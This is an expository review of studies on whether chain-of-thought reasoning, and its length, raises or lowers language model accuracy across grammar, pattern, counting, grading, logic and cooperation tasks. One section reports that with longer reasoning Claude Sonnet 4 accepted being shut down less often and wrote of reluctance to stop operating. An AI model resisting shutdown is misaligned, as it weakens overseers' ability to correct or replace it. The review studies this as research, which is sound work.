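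Liu and colleagues print one failure that shows how the reasoning goes wrong. The new string was DGBDQC, and the 15 examples included FDMQUQC, DGUMQR and DGBDC. GPT-4o wrote that all the examples have seven letters, although nine are shorter. It listed the letters that could appear in each position, then rejected DGBDQC for having only six letters.

The string is valid. Each pair of neighbouring letters in it (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) appears in the examples, so a model making a rough comparison of letter pairs would have been more likely to accept it. A network can make many such comparisons in parallel in a single pass. But telling GPT-4o to use letter pairs in its reasoning raised its accuracy only to 68.4%.

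The paper doesn't report GPT-4o's direct answer to this question. The answer it gave after reasoning follows from the trace, so the model didn't reason to one conclusion and state another.

The 36.3-point drop highlighted in the paper's abstract is the difference between two models' scores. Liu and colleagues could not turn off reasoning in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so they compared its 57.7% on 440 of the questions with the 94.0% GPT-4o scored on the same questions when answering directly. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4o's own scores, which fell to 62.5% with reasoning.

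Reasoning also lowered accuracy when models had to match a face to one of five images. Over 500 problems, all six vision-language models scored lower when they reasoned first, though one model's drop could easily have been chance. Reasoning had mixed effects on the three remaining tasks. When GPT-4o had to judge whether two statements could both be true, reasoning raised its accuracy from 53% to 94% on one dataset.

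### Learning patterns from examples

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found a similar effect on a wider range of tasks. Each question gives the model some inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, and the model has to produce the output for a new input. The researchers tested 16 models without built-in long reasoning on 8,594 questions from nine datasets. Direct answers beat reasoned ones by an average of 5.1 points, a relative advantage of about 20%. The advantage was largest on puzzles made of symbols, and it grew with the number of examples on the two datasets where the researchers could vary that number.

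A chain of thought puts several hundred tokens between the examples and the answer, which might lower accuracy regardless of their content. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had six models recite Shakespeare sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. On two datasets, however, filler lowered accuracy less than the models' own reasoning did, even when the filler was longer. Both the added distance and the content of the reasoning therefore seem to affect accuracy.

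They also tried keeping the content of the reasoning while removing the distance it put between the examples and the answer. They took each model's reasoning, had another model delete its conclusion, and placed the rest above the examples. The original model then had to answer immediately. Accuracy recovered substantially but remained below that of direct answers without the extra text.

For the questions that a model answered correctly after reasoning, Zheng and colleagues checked whether its direct answer was also right and whether it could state the hidden rule in a separate test. On a dataset of number lists, cases with a right direct answer and a wrong rule were 7.5 times as common as the reverse. On MiniSCAN, where the model translates strings of invented words, they were 3.6 times as common. The researchers conclude that reasoned answers draw on an implicit process similar to direct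 answering, which can lead to a right answer even when the stated reasoning is bad.

In one published example, the hidden rule was to return everything after the first zero in a list. Llama 3.1 405B described a different and much more complicated rule, and wrote a Python function for it that would have returned [89, 21, 53, 40]. The model then gave the right answer, [53, 40, 93].

The example is more persuasive than the ratios. Stating a rule that works for every input is harder than getting one output right, so wrong rules would often accompany right direct answers even if the direct process contributed nothing to the reasoned answer. The analysis also covers only questions with right reasoned answers, which are one column of the earlier paired table, so it cannot show how often reasoning replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

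Reasoning models did no better overall. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, against 26.5% for direct answers from DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, averaged 18.7% and 13.5%. The reasoning models used about 40 times as many output tokens. The experiment did not include direct answers from any reasoning model, so it cannot show how reasoning changed any one model's answers.

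### Current models with reasoning off and on

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, first released in 2022, tested language models with cognitive reflection tests, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. Even when told to give the shortest possible answer and not explain it, ChatGPT models solved a great majority of the questions, though reasoning helped them avoid more of the obvious wrong answers. A model's direct answer is therefore not necessarily the hasty one a person might give, although the models may have seen similar puzzles in training.

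*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) tested 11 recent open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, plus Claude Haiku 5.5. The models had to judge whether it makes sense for someone called Robin to say, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The statement could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The test used 200 such sentences and five wordings of the question. Turning reasoning on made every model family less likely to accept the sentences, though by very different amounts.

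The researchers then kept the sentence but changed the situation so that it made sense: Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet, then adds a comment of her own. This raised acceptance by 40 points with reasoning off and 53 points with it on. As a control, they had Robin say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on the worksheet and made no more sense than before. Acceptance of this sentence rose by 10 points with reasoning off and fell by 4 with it on. The models were sensitive to the difference between reading and asserting even without reasoning, but their judgements depended more specifically on that difference when they reasoned.

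The traces suggest that reasoning helps by getting the model to write out a rule it remembers. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their traces.

Reasoning also made the models less consistent in one respect. In separate prompts, the models rated how likely Robin was to say the sentence in each of 12 situations, and how likely she was to be in each situation given that she had said it. Sometimes a model treated a situation as possible in the second task even though it had ruled out her saying the sentence in that situation in the first. With reasoning on, the rate of these mismatches rose by 20 to 37 percentage points in every model family, to between 27% and 58%. Like the acceptance rates, these figures are averages, so they do not show which individual judgements changed.

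Other tests of recent models also give mixed results. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, reports that extended thinking helped models work out what people mean in a social setting, but hurt their performance on questions about everyday physics and questions that depend on which part of a sentence a word applies to. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) associates longer reasoning with failure on tests of whether a model can track other people's beliefs.

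Reasoning can therefore still lower accuracy, but that doesn't show whether the best current models would fail Liu and colleagues' grammar task. The effect already varied by model in 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher with reasoning and GPT-4o scored 23 points lower. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the grammar result but applies it to tests of social bias.

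### Skipping the thinking block

A researcher can prefill a reasoning model's thinking block with a sentence such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", close the block, and let the model continue. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compares this method, called NoThinking, with ordinary thinking.

With no limit on length, NoThinking matched thinking on two theorem-proving benchmarks while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other benchmarks, it used far fewer tokens but solved fewer problems.

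The researchers then gave both methods similar token budgets. On a single attempt, NoThinking was more accurate when the budget was small, except on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and thinking was more accurate when the budget was large. But with several attempts, NoThinking did better at every budget on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. At around 3,500 tokens, for example, NoThinking did worse with one attempt but better with two or more.

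Unless that reversal is due to sampling error, the model must have solved some questions more often with the thinking block skipped. If thinking had been at least as likely to succeed on every question, it would also have been at least as likely to succeed in two attempts. Because the published curves are averages, they do not show which questions the model solved more often without thinking, or how many there were.

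With NoThinking, the model can still write out a solution after the closed thinking block, so its answers are usually not direct answers. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) used NoThinking as a baseline for models including QwQ-32B and allowed 10,000 tokens for the response. The comparison with normal thinking is therefore between two ways of writing out reasoning. It shows that a long thinking block can be an inefficient use of tokens, but provides little evidence about answers given without reasoning.

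### How the method can create a gap

Scores with and without reasoning may differ because of how researchers ran the experiment. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model chose the best of four apartments based on a long list of features. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 44% without reasoning to 5% with it, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model often gave no answer after its reasoning, and counting those responses as changed answers would exaggerate the disagreement.

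The wording of the prompt matters too. *The Curse of CoT* required models to put their reasoning in one labelled field and their answer in another, which might affect how well they reason. *To Think or Not To Think* found that on multiple-choice questions, models often picked an option and worked backwards to justify it. They did this less when they had to reach a conclusion before matching it to the options. Multiple-choice results may therefore not reflect how a model would reason on an open question.

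Token budgets can also skew these comparisons. Under a tight limit, the software interrupts the reasoning and forces an answer, so NoThinking may win because the other method didn't get to finish. Without a limit, reasoning gets more computation. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods equal computation, for instance by combining direct answers from several versions of a prompt. Researchers can still use an equal budget to test which method uses tokens better, or remove the limit to test whether reasoning helps at all.

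Finally, a supposedly direct answer may contain reasoning. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning traces, reports that some models resume thinking after a researcher has closed the thinking block, with or without producing a second closing marker. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), also a survey, adds that models may ignore an instruction to answer directly, or discard a correct answer they have been given and start thinking again. Counting these answers as direct can make reasoning look less useful than it is.

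Liu and colleagues avoided most of this by capping direct answers at 10 tokens, too few for useful reasoning. Covert reasoning and unequal computation therefore can't easily explain GPT-4o's drop on the grammar task, since the model did worse when it reasoned, even though it had more tokens.

### The case for one policy

A single policy can explain even that result, without a second mode competing with it. Suppose that a model has learned, largely from mathematics, that the conclusion of a written trace is usually more reliable than an immediate answer, and that it therefore always follows its traces, including on the grammar questions. Its accuracy with reasoning then equals the share of its traces that reach the right verdict. For GPT-4o that share would be 64%, even though it gets 87.5% right when it answers directly. On mathematics, the same policy raises accuracy because the traces are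 better than the immediate answers.

Two experiments support this explanation. One is the third task on which Liu and colleagues found that reasoning hurt performance. The model learns to sort ten vehicles into two classes. The climate a vehicle suits predicts its class about 80% of the time, and its licence plate identifies the class exactly. The model guesses each vehicle's class, learns whether it was right, and goes through the list up to 15 times. Over 240 lists, GPT-4o averaged 2.9 passes to get every vehicle right when answering directly and 12.5 when reasoning. With reasoning, it stalled at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the climate rule.

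The researchers then told GPT-4o to concentrate on the licence plate and check whether it had seen that plate before. In all 15 trials, it was perfect on the second pass both with and without reasoning. Changing the prompt removed the gap with no change to the weights, which suggests that the reasoning had been drawing attention to the wrong information. A two-modes account would need the further assumption that the instruction changed what the reasoning mode does, and the content of the reasoning text would then explain most of the result.

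In the other experiment, Zheng, Chen and colleagues moved the reasoning above the examples. The models answered immediately, so any separate direct-answer mode should have produced the answers. They still did worse than when they answered without the reasoning text, so at least part of the harm came from the content of the text. The evidence is imperfect because another model had edited the reasoning and the added text made the prompt longer.

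Two points also favour separately trained modes. Sprague and colleagues note that developers train current models on a great deal of chain-of-thought data, and that Llama 3.1 reasons by default when given a reasoning problem. A model may therefore have learned to give brief answers and worked solutions from different sets of examples, even if nobody built a switch between them. And when a reasoning model starts thinking again after being told not to, training has evidently given it a strong tendency to reason. But that tendency concerns whether the model writes a trace, and doesn't show that the model has a separate preference about what the answer should be.

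The Llama 3.1 405B example comes closest to showing such a preference, because the right answer could not have come from the function the model had just written, so something in the question must have influenced it some other way. But a single policy can respond to both the question and the trace, as in the 24-and-48 illustration, and the example doesn't show that the same influence also produces the model's direct answer.

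## Experiments that lengthen the reasoning: overthinking and inverse scaling

Researchers can also leave a model's reasoning on and vary its length. When accuracy falls as the model spends more tokens reasoning, they call the pattern inverse scaling in test-time compute. This pattern is harder to interpret than a gap between answers with and without reasoning. The model normally controls the length of its own reasoning, so a mistake in the reasoning may have made it longer.

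### Two meanings of overthinking

At first, "overthinking" mostly meant using more tokens than a question needed. *Do Not Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Xingyu Chen and colleagues, December 2024) showed, according to Gema and colleagues, that reasoning models used many more tokens than ordinary models on simple arithmetic and gained almost no accuracy. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (2025) measures overthinking as the average number of tokens a model uses on a question beyond the fewest observed for that question, so a model can overthink a lot by this measure and still answer every question correctly.

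The second meaning of overthinking is that further reasoning turns a right answer wrong. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) separate the two meanings in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They split each reasoning trace at its line breaks and force the model to answer before any reasoning and again after each line. They count any reasoning after the first right answer as overthinking, and call it "verbose" if the final answer is still right and "harmful" if it is wrong.

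"Underthinking" has two meanings as well. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), it means switching between lines of thought too often. On two hard benchmarks, the largest DeepSeek-R1 was the more accurate model but showed more of this switching in its wrong answers. Other researchers use the term for reasoning too little on a hard question.

### Scoring too much and too little reasoning together

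Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models for overthinking on easy questions and too little reasoning on hard ones. The 1,460 easy questions include converting the length of a one-metre rod to centimetres. A correct answer to an easy question gets full credit if the model used no thinking tokens, three quarters if it used 250, and nothing if it used 1,000 or more. The hard set has 550 puzzles and 60 competition mathematics problems, scored on accuracy alone. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two results, so it is low if either one is low.

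| Model | Thinking | Easy questions right | Thinking tokens per easy question | Easy score after token penalty | Hard questions right | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 97.4% | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 95.9% | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 98.1% | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7% | 24.3 |

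Thinking made both models slightly more accurate on the easy questions, so their overthinking there mostly meant using unnecessary words. No model did well on both halves. OpenAI's o3 had the best combined score, 71.1.

How the researchers chose the questions partly explains this pattern. They kept a general easy question only if Llama 4 Maverick gave the expected answer eight times out of eight. They kept a type of hard puzzle only if a tiny Qwen model with thinking beat a much larger one without it by more than 10 points. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model matches its effort to the question, and wasn't built to find questions on which reasoning makes answers worse.

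### Counting two things

Gema and colleagues searched for such questions. In their main task, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions two things, such as an apple and an orange, along with one to five distractors. The answer is always 2. The distractors are statements about probabilities and other numbers in 2,500 of the questions, and snippets of Python code in another 2,500.

The researchers tested nine models. In the controlled setup, they varied the length of the reasoning by giving the model a token budget in the prompt and telling it to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, they varied the effort level instead. Larger budgets produced longer traces, but the relationship was loose, so they plotted the average accuracy at each budget against the average number of tokens the model actually used.

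In the natural setup, the prompt doesn't specify a length. The model answers each question five times, and the researchers rank the five responses from shortest to longest. They then compare accuracy across the ranks, grouping all the shortest responses together, all the second shortest together, and so on.

| Model | Number distractors, controlled | Number distractors, natural | Code distractors, controlled | Code distractors, natural |
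|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Falls from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | Similar fall | Falls from nearly 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| OpenAI o3 | Stable | Slight fall | Rises | Rises with one distractor, less clear with more |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors | Stable | Stable |

OpenAI's o3 improved on the code distractors, but the company's models started so low on that task that Opus 4 still beat them after its own accuracy had fallen.

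Gema and colleagues also tried distracting the models with irrelevant remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases and language models, including a claim that 90% of models agree the total is 4. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every reasoning length, dropping by about 2 points at most. The models seem to have been vulnerable mainly to distractors that looked usable in a calculation.

Another 812 questions imitate famous puzzles. One describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 again became less accurate with larger reasoning budgets. But o3 did better with more distractors, perhaps because these made the puzzle harder to recognise. Gema and colleagues suggest that training has led models to treat familiar puzzles as needing difficult solutions.

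### A trace that comes back to the distractors

One published example involves a board game and a video game. The prompt gives a 13% chance that they are imported and a 61% chance that they came from particular friends. It also includes a friend's opinion that there are very unlikely to be more than 38 games and that the number is very likely to be even. The question is how many games there are.

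With thinking off, Claude Opus 4 listed the facts and added one and one in its visible reply before answering 2, so this wasn't strictly a direct answer.

With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the trace begins with "at least 2 games". The model then writes that it is probably overcomplicating the problem and that the total could be exactly 2. Next it writes that such precise percentages might indicate something more complex. It looks for an even number below 38 that relates to the percentages and proposes 26, which is 13 times 2.

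The model then returns to the simple reading and writes that two games satisfy every condition. But it goes back to the percentages, adds that the word "Calculate" suggests more than counting, and chooses 26. In its visible reply, the model defends 26 as an even number below 38 that uses the figures in the prompt.

This is harmful overthinking, but the final answer agrees with the trace. The two-modes reading could treat 2 as a fast answer that recurred and was rejected each time. The one-policy reading requires fewer assumptions. The model was told to fill thousands of tokens, its prompt was full of unused numbers, and each new passage about the percentages gave it more text pointing away from 2.

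### Predicting grades and solving logic puzzles

Gema and colleagues also had the models predict the grades of 500 real students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts about how they spent their time. Hours of study predicted the actual grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4's reasoning budget increased, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep, stress and physical activity.

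One student, whose actual grade was 7.3, studied for 6.2 hours a day and exercised for 9. Opus 4 predicted a grade of 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In both reasoning traces, the model discussed at length the exercise and how exhausting it must be.

Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini made larger errors as their reasoning budgets grew, but Qwen3-32B improved and several models showed no clear trend. In the natural setup, most results were flat or noisy.

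Adding 8 or 16 worked examples, each giving another student's details and grade, made every model more accurate. It also removed the decline in accuracy with longer reasoning for every model except o3-mini. The models looked for the most similar student and predicted a grade close to theirs. As in the vehicle-sorting task, changing the prompt fixed most of the problem. But when the examples were unrepresentative, drawn from a different group of students, the errors were large and longer reasoning did not change them.

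The third task consisted of 200 logic puzzles with up to eight people in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favourite flower and so on. The model had to work out from a list of clues where a particular person stood. In the natural setup, accuracy fell for all nine models as the reasoning got longer. In the controlled setup, the three Claude models and o3-mini generally improved with longer reasoning, though Opus 4's accuracy rose, dipped and then recovered. Most of the other models showed no clear trend.

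### Questions about being shut down

Gema and colleagues also ran 15 sets of questions about attitudes that matter for AI safety. One set of 953 questions asks how the model feels about things like being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71–72% for R1.

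Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to say that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often wrote about reluctance and concern at losing the chance to help people, but questioned whether these preferences were real or simulated.

The brief denial could be a response that Anthropic trained separately, which would fit the two-modes reading. But the answers also differed between budgets of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, which a simple switch between two modes would not predict, because thinking was on in both cases. With the smaller budget, the model already acknowledged a preference for continuing to operate but discussed it in practical terms, while with the larger one it used more emotional language.

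Gema and colleagues chose this set because it showed a clear pattern. Most of the other results, across 15 sets and nine models, were flat or noisy, so this result is weak evidence that longer reasoning generally makes models express a stronger preference for survival.

### Where accuracy held up

On four standard sets of arithmetic word problems, longer reasoning made almost no difference to Sonnet 4, o4-mini or o3. One of the four, GSM-IC, includes irrelevant facts in each problem, and the researchers kept only the most confusing versions of these problems. However, even with large budgets, the models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on the word problems, and fewer than on the counting questions, so the result doesn't show what effect much longer reasoning would have had.

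The same three models did nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a collection of tasks on which larger language models had done worse than smaller ones. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning. The exception was a task that asks for an unexpected ending to a well-known phrase, where Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, though longer reasoning did not lower its accuracy further. So most weaknesses that grow with model size do not also grow with reasoning length.

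Results were also mixed on factual questions, where *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that the benefit of extra reasoning leveled off.

### Long traces as a symptom

Models tend to write more on harder questions, and they are also more likely to get those questions wrong. Across different questions, accuracy would therefore fall with length even if the extra reasoning did no harm. The natural setup avoids this problem by comparing five responses to the same question.

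But it doesn't avoid a similar problem within each question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a model's attempts at a puzzle go smoothly, take 2,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. In the other half, the model makes a mistake, runs into a contradiction and spends 8,000 tokens trying to recover, which works 50% of the time. The shortest of five attempts is then right about 89% of the time and the longest about 51%. The graph would show severe inverse scaling, even though the extra tokens caused none of the errors and helped the model recover in some attempts.

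The logic puzzles show a similar pattern. In the natural setup, the model worked through the clues in order in its shortest traces, while in its longest it tested many arrangements and kept doubting earlier deductions. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reviews similar findings from other studies, in which shorter answers were more often right and long traces grew mainly because the model kept revising its work. Revision could cause the errors or be a response to them, and ranking traces by length is not enough to determine which.

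Controlled budgets are a better test of the effect of length because every question gets every budget, however the reasoning is going. Apart from chance, a difference in accuracy between budgets must come from the instruction. R1's fall from 70% to 30% probably reflects which of its traces become long more than the effect of length, because no such fall appeared when the researchers set the budget. For the same reason, the fall in all nine models on the logic puzzles is doubtful evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

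Besides lengthening the reasoning, an order to spend 16,384 tokens counting two games may imply that the question is a trick. Gema and colleagues partly checked this by telling the models that they didn't need to use the whole budget. All three Claude models still became less accurate with larger budgets on the number distractors. With the code distractors, Opus 4's accuracy fell less than under the strict order. The order therefore explains some of the lost accuracy but not all, although even the softer prompt mentions a large budget.

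The zero-token point also differs from the others because the researchers turned thinking off and told the model not to think. Part of the drop in accuracy from that point could come from turning reasoning on rather than from making it longer. Still, the Claude results on the counting questions are the study's best evidence that making a model reason for longer can reduce its accuracy.

### More reasoning as more randomness

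Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made models reason for longer by replacing the closing marker with the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to end its reasoning. They used three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek R1's output. On GSM8K, the smallest model's score rose from 82.2% with its usual 385 tokens to 87.3% with about 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with about 16,000.

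Ghosal and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning mainly makes the answers more variable. They illustrate this with a model whose answers are numbers scattered around an average in a bell curve. The reward is another bell curve, centred on the best answer. Let d be the distance between the two centres, and let S be the sum of the two curves' variances. The expected reward is then proportional to

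(1/√S) · exp(−d² / 2S).

As the answers spread out, more of them land near the best answer, which raises the exponential term. But they also become less concentrated, which lowers 1/√S. The expression is largest when S = d². With d = 2 and a reward curve of variance 1, it equals 0.135 when every answer is the same, 0.303 when the answers have variance 3, and 0.221 when they have variance 15. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls, although the model's average answer never improves. If the average answer is close enough to the best one (d² less than the variance of the reward curve), any extra spread lowers the reward.

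To test this, the researchers let the smallest model reason, inserted "Wait" some number of times, and then sampled several final answers. They measured the entropy of those answers, which is zero if they are all the same and grows as they become more varied. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to about 6,100 tokens. On the MATH-500 benchmark, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, and then to 3.0 as accuracy fell below its starting level.

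Entropy and accuracy changed together, but this doesn't show that greater variety caused the early gains, since a model also becomes more accurate when it finds and corrects a mistake. Answers in these benchmarks are either right or wrong, so spreading probability over more answers helps only if the right one is among them. The researchers also measured how much the answers vary after a given trace, π(y | x, z), which is different from how much the reasoned answers vary over all the traces the model might write.

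The later decline also has a simpler explanation. Repeatedly preventing the model from stopping, so that a 385-token solution grows to 16,000 tokens, is very different from how it normally runs, and that alone may cause errors.

A second experiment supports the idea that noise matters. The researchers used the same 16,000 tokens for many separate traces and took the most common answer. For the smallest model on GSM8K, this raised accuracy by 10.1%, while forcing one long trace lowered it by 11.8%. Voting removes random errors, so many of the model's errors must have been random.

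The variance account also fits part of Gema and colleagues' results. Claude Opus 4 started near 100% accuracy on the counting questions, so more varied answers could only lower its score. But the account doesn't fit the grade predictions, where longer reasoning systematically shifted the model's reliance from study towards sleep and stress. Random variation would weaken the link between predicted grades and study, but it wouldn't strengthen the link with sleep.

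If the variance account is right, much of the disagreement between short and long reasoning is sampling noise, which excess disagreement subtracts, and two long traces would often disagree with each other too. None of these studies reports how often two long traces disagree.

### Right answers lost on the way

Caldarella and colleagues compared each model's normal accuracy with the accuracy it would have if it always stopped at its first right answer.

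| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Normal reasoning | Stopping at the first right answer | Right at some point, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The last column is the difference between the previous two, allowing for rounding. No one could achieve the accuracies in the fourth column in practice, because finding the stopping point requires the answer key.

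These rates are far higher than the 3.4% that *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* found in a small model. One reason may be that a single right answer anywhere in the trace is enough to count. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives four options per question, and Qwen3 wrote about 125 lines for each. A model that guessed at random, independently each time, on just ten of those lines would pick the right option at least once 94% of the time.

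Lucky guesses are much less likely on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, though the exam has only 30 problems a year. Caldarella and colleagues also argue against luck as the explanation. Among questions that a vision-language model got right at some point, it ended up wrong on 24% of open questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. If lucky guesses explained these reversals, they should be more common on multiple-choice questions. However, the open questions may have been harder.

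The researchers also tried ending the reasoning once the forced answer had stayed the same for several lines, a rule that needs no answer key. With a wait of two lines, the average trace of the vision-language models shrank from 17.2 lines to 5.1. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Stopping early evidently prevented more recoveries from wrong answers than losses of right ones, so the later reasoning improved accuracy on average.

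A second model read 4,842 of the harmful traces and classified their errors. The model being tested had usually made a faulty inference or misread the image on a second look, and calculation errors were never the most common type for any combination of model and benchmark. In one example, the model correctly counted six bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five. Such mistakes are easy to explain under the one-policy reading because they occur in text that the model goes on to use.

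### Tests published in 2026

The closest follow-up to Gema and colleagues is *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which repeats their method of ranking five answers by length. Without distractors, accuracy fell with length on two benchmarks and rose on two others. With misleading passages added to the prompt, accuracy fell with length on all four benchmarks for every model tested. This supports the view that distractors and long traces are associated with errors, but ranking answers by length does not show whether the extra reasoning causes the errors.

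The effect of reasoning may also depend on model size. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) places stray instructions inside reference text and checks whether a model wrongly follows them. Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters did worse with thinking turned on, while larger ones seemed to benefit. The larger models also had a different architecture, so size might not be the reason. Training can matter as well. In audio models, *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that longer reasoning hurt performance at first but improved it after training that rewarded the reasoning process.

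These studies use their own tasks, so they don't show whether today's strongest models would still fail to count two games. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and their questions are public, so a newer model could do well because it has seen them. Researchers also couldn't repeat the zero-token condition on Claude Opus 5.5, because its thinking is always on.

Even when researchers can run the same questions, "more reasoning" may mean one longer trace, many traces with a vote on the final answer, or a search through partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that treating these as a single budget makes results hard to compare. The paper also publishes 1.4 million sampled attempts from open models.

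## Cooperation, moral judgement and honesty with and without reasoning

The counting and grammar questions had an answer key, but questions about what to do, such as whether to share money or take credit for a colleague's work, often have none. The shutdown questions, on which Claude Sonnet 4's answers changed with its reasoning budget, also had none.

Researchers can still measure whether reasoning changes the choice, but a change could have several explanations. The model may now favour a different outcome, have worked out the consequences more accurately, or have interpreted the prompt differently, for instance as a request for the winning move in a game.

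Several of the best-known results come from comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model. The two models also differ in training, and that alone could change the choice. Turning reasoning on and off in one model avoids this problem because the weights stay the same.

### The temptation to withhold

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses games from behavioural economics. In its public goods game, four players start with 100 points each. Each player either contributes all 100 to a group project or keeps them, without knowing what the others choose. The project doubles the contributions and splits them equally among all four players, including any who kept their points.

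| Other players who contribute | Points after contributing | Points after keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

If the other three players contribute, their 300 points become 600, which gives each of the four players 150. A player who kept 100 therefore ends with 250. If that player had contributed too, the 400 points would have become 800, and each player would have 200. Keeping the points earns a player 50 more than contributing in every row. But if all four keep their points, each ends with 100, half of what they would have if all contributed.

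In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players starts with 100 points and can keep them or give them to the other, who receives 200. Both end with 200 if both give, and with 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player with 300.

The prompts give the rules and ask which option the model chooses. They don't specify whether the aim is to earn points, help the group or act as a person would. They describe everything else, including "preferable strategies", as uncertain.

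### The same weights with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado ran the public goods game 100 times in each condition. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When the prompt required it to list reasoning steps before its conclusion, the contribution rate dropped steeply as the number of steps rose to five or six, and was 33% with 15 steps.

The squared difference between these rates puts the excess disagreement at about 40 percentage points, far too much to be sampling noise.

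In one trial with five steps, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of each option and compared them. In the last step, it considered uncertainty and the need to "ensure self-interest". The prompt had left the goal open and hadn't mentioned self-interest, so that goal came from the model's reasoning. The one-policy reading can easily explain the drop, since the choice to keep the points follows from that reasoning.

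In another condition, GPT-4o answered and then received the instruction "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This cut cooperation by 57.7%. Reasoning may not account for the whole drop, because a request to answer again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong.

Li and Shirado then tested four pairs of models or settings, again with 100 trials each. They added a dictator game, in which the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. Each cell below shows the result without built-in reasoning first, then the result with it.

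| Pair | Same model? | Contributed in public goods game | Gave in prisoner's dilemma | Average points given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | Yes | 99%, 93% | 100%, 96% | 41.0, 32.1 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | No | 96%, 20% | 95%, 16% | 49.6, 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | No | 100%, 2% | 96%, 3% | 47.3, 29.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | No | 23%, 0% | 3%, 0% | 48.8, 27.6 |

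The very large drops all come from pairs of different models. The Claude pair is the only one with the same weights, and its choice changed in few trials of the two cooperation games.

Claude's result in the dictator game is more revealing because the game requires hardly any calculation. Claude loses exactly one point for each point it gives away, so better arithmetic can't explain why it gave about 9 points less with thinking on. Either the reasoning changed how Claude weighed its own points against its partner's, or it led Claude to treat the exercise as a contest for points. A prompt that stated the goal could separate these explanations, but Li and Shirado left the goal open throughout.

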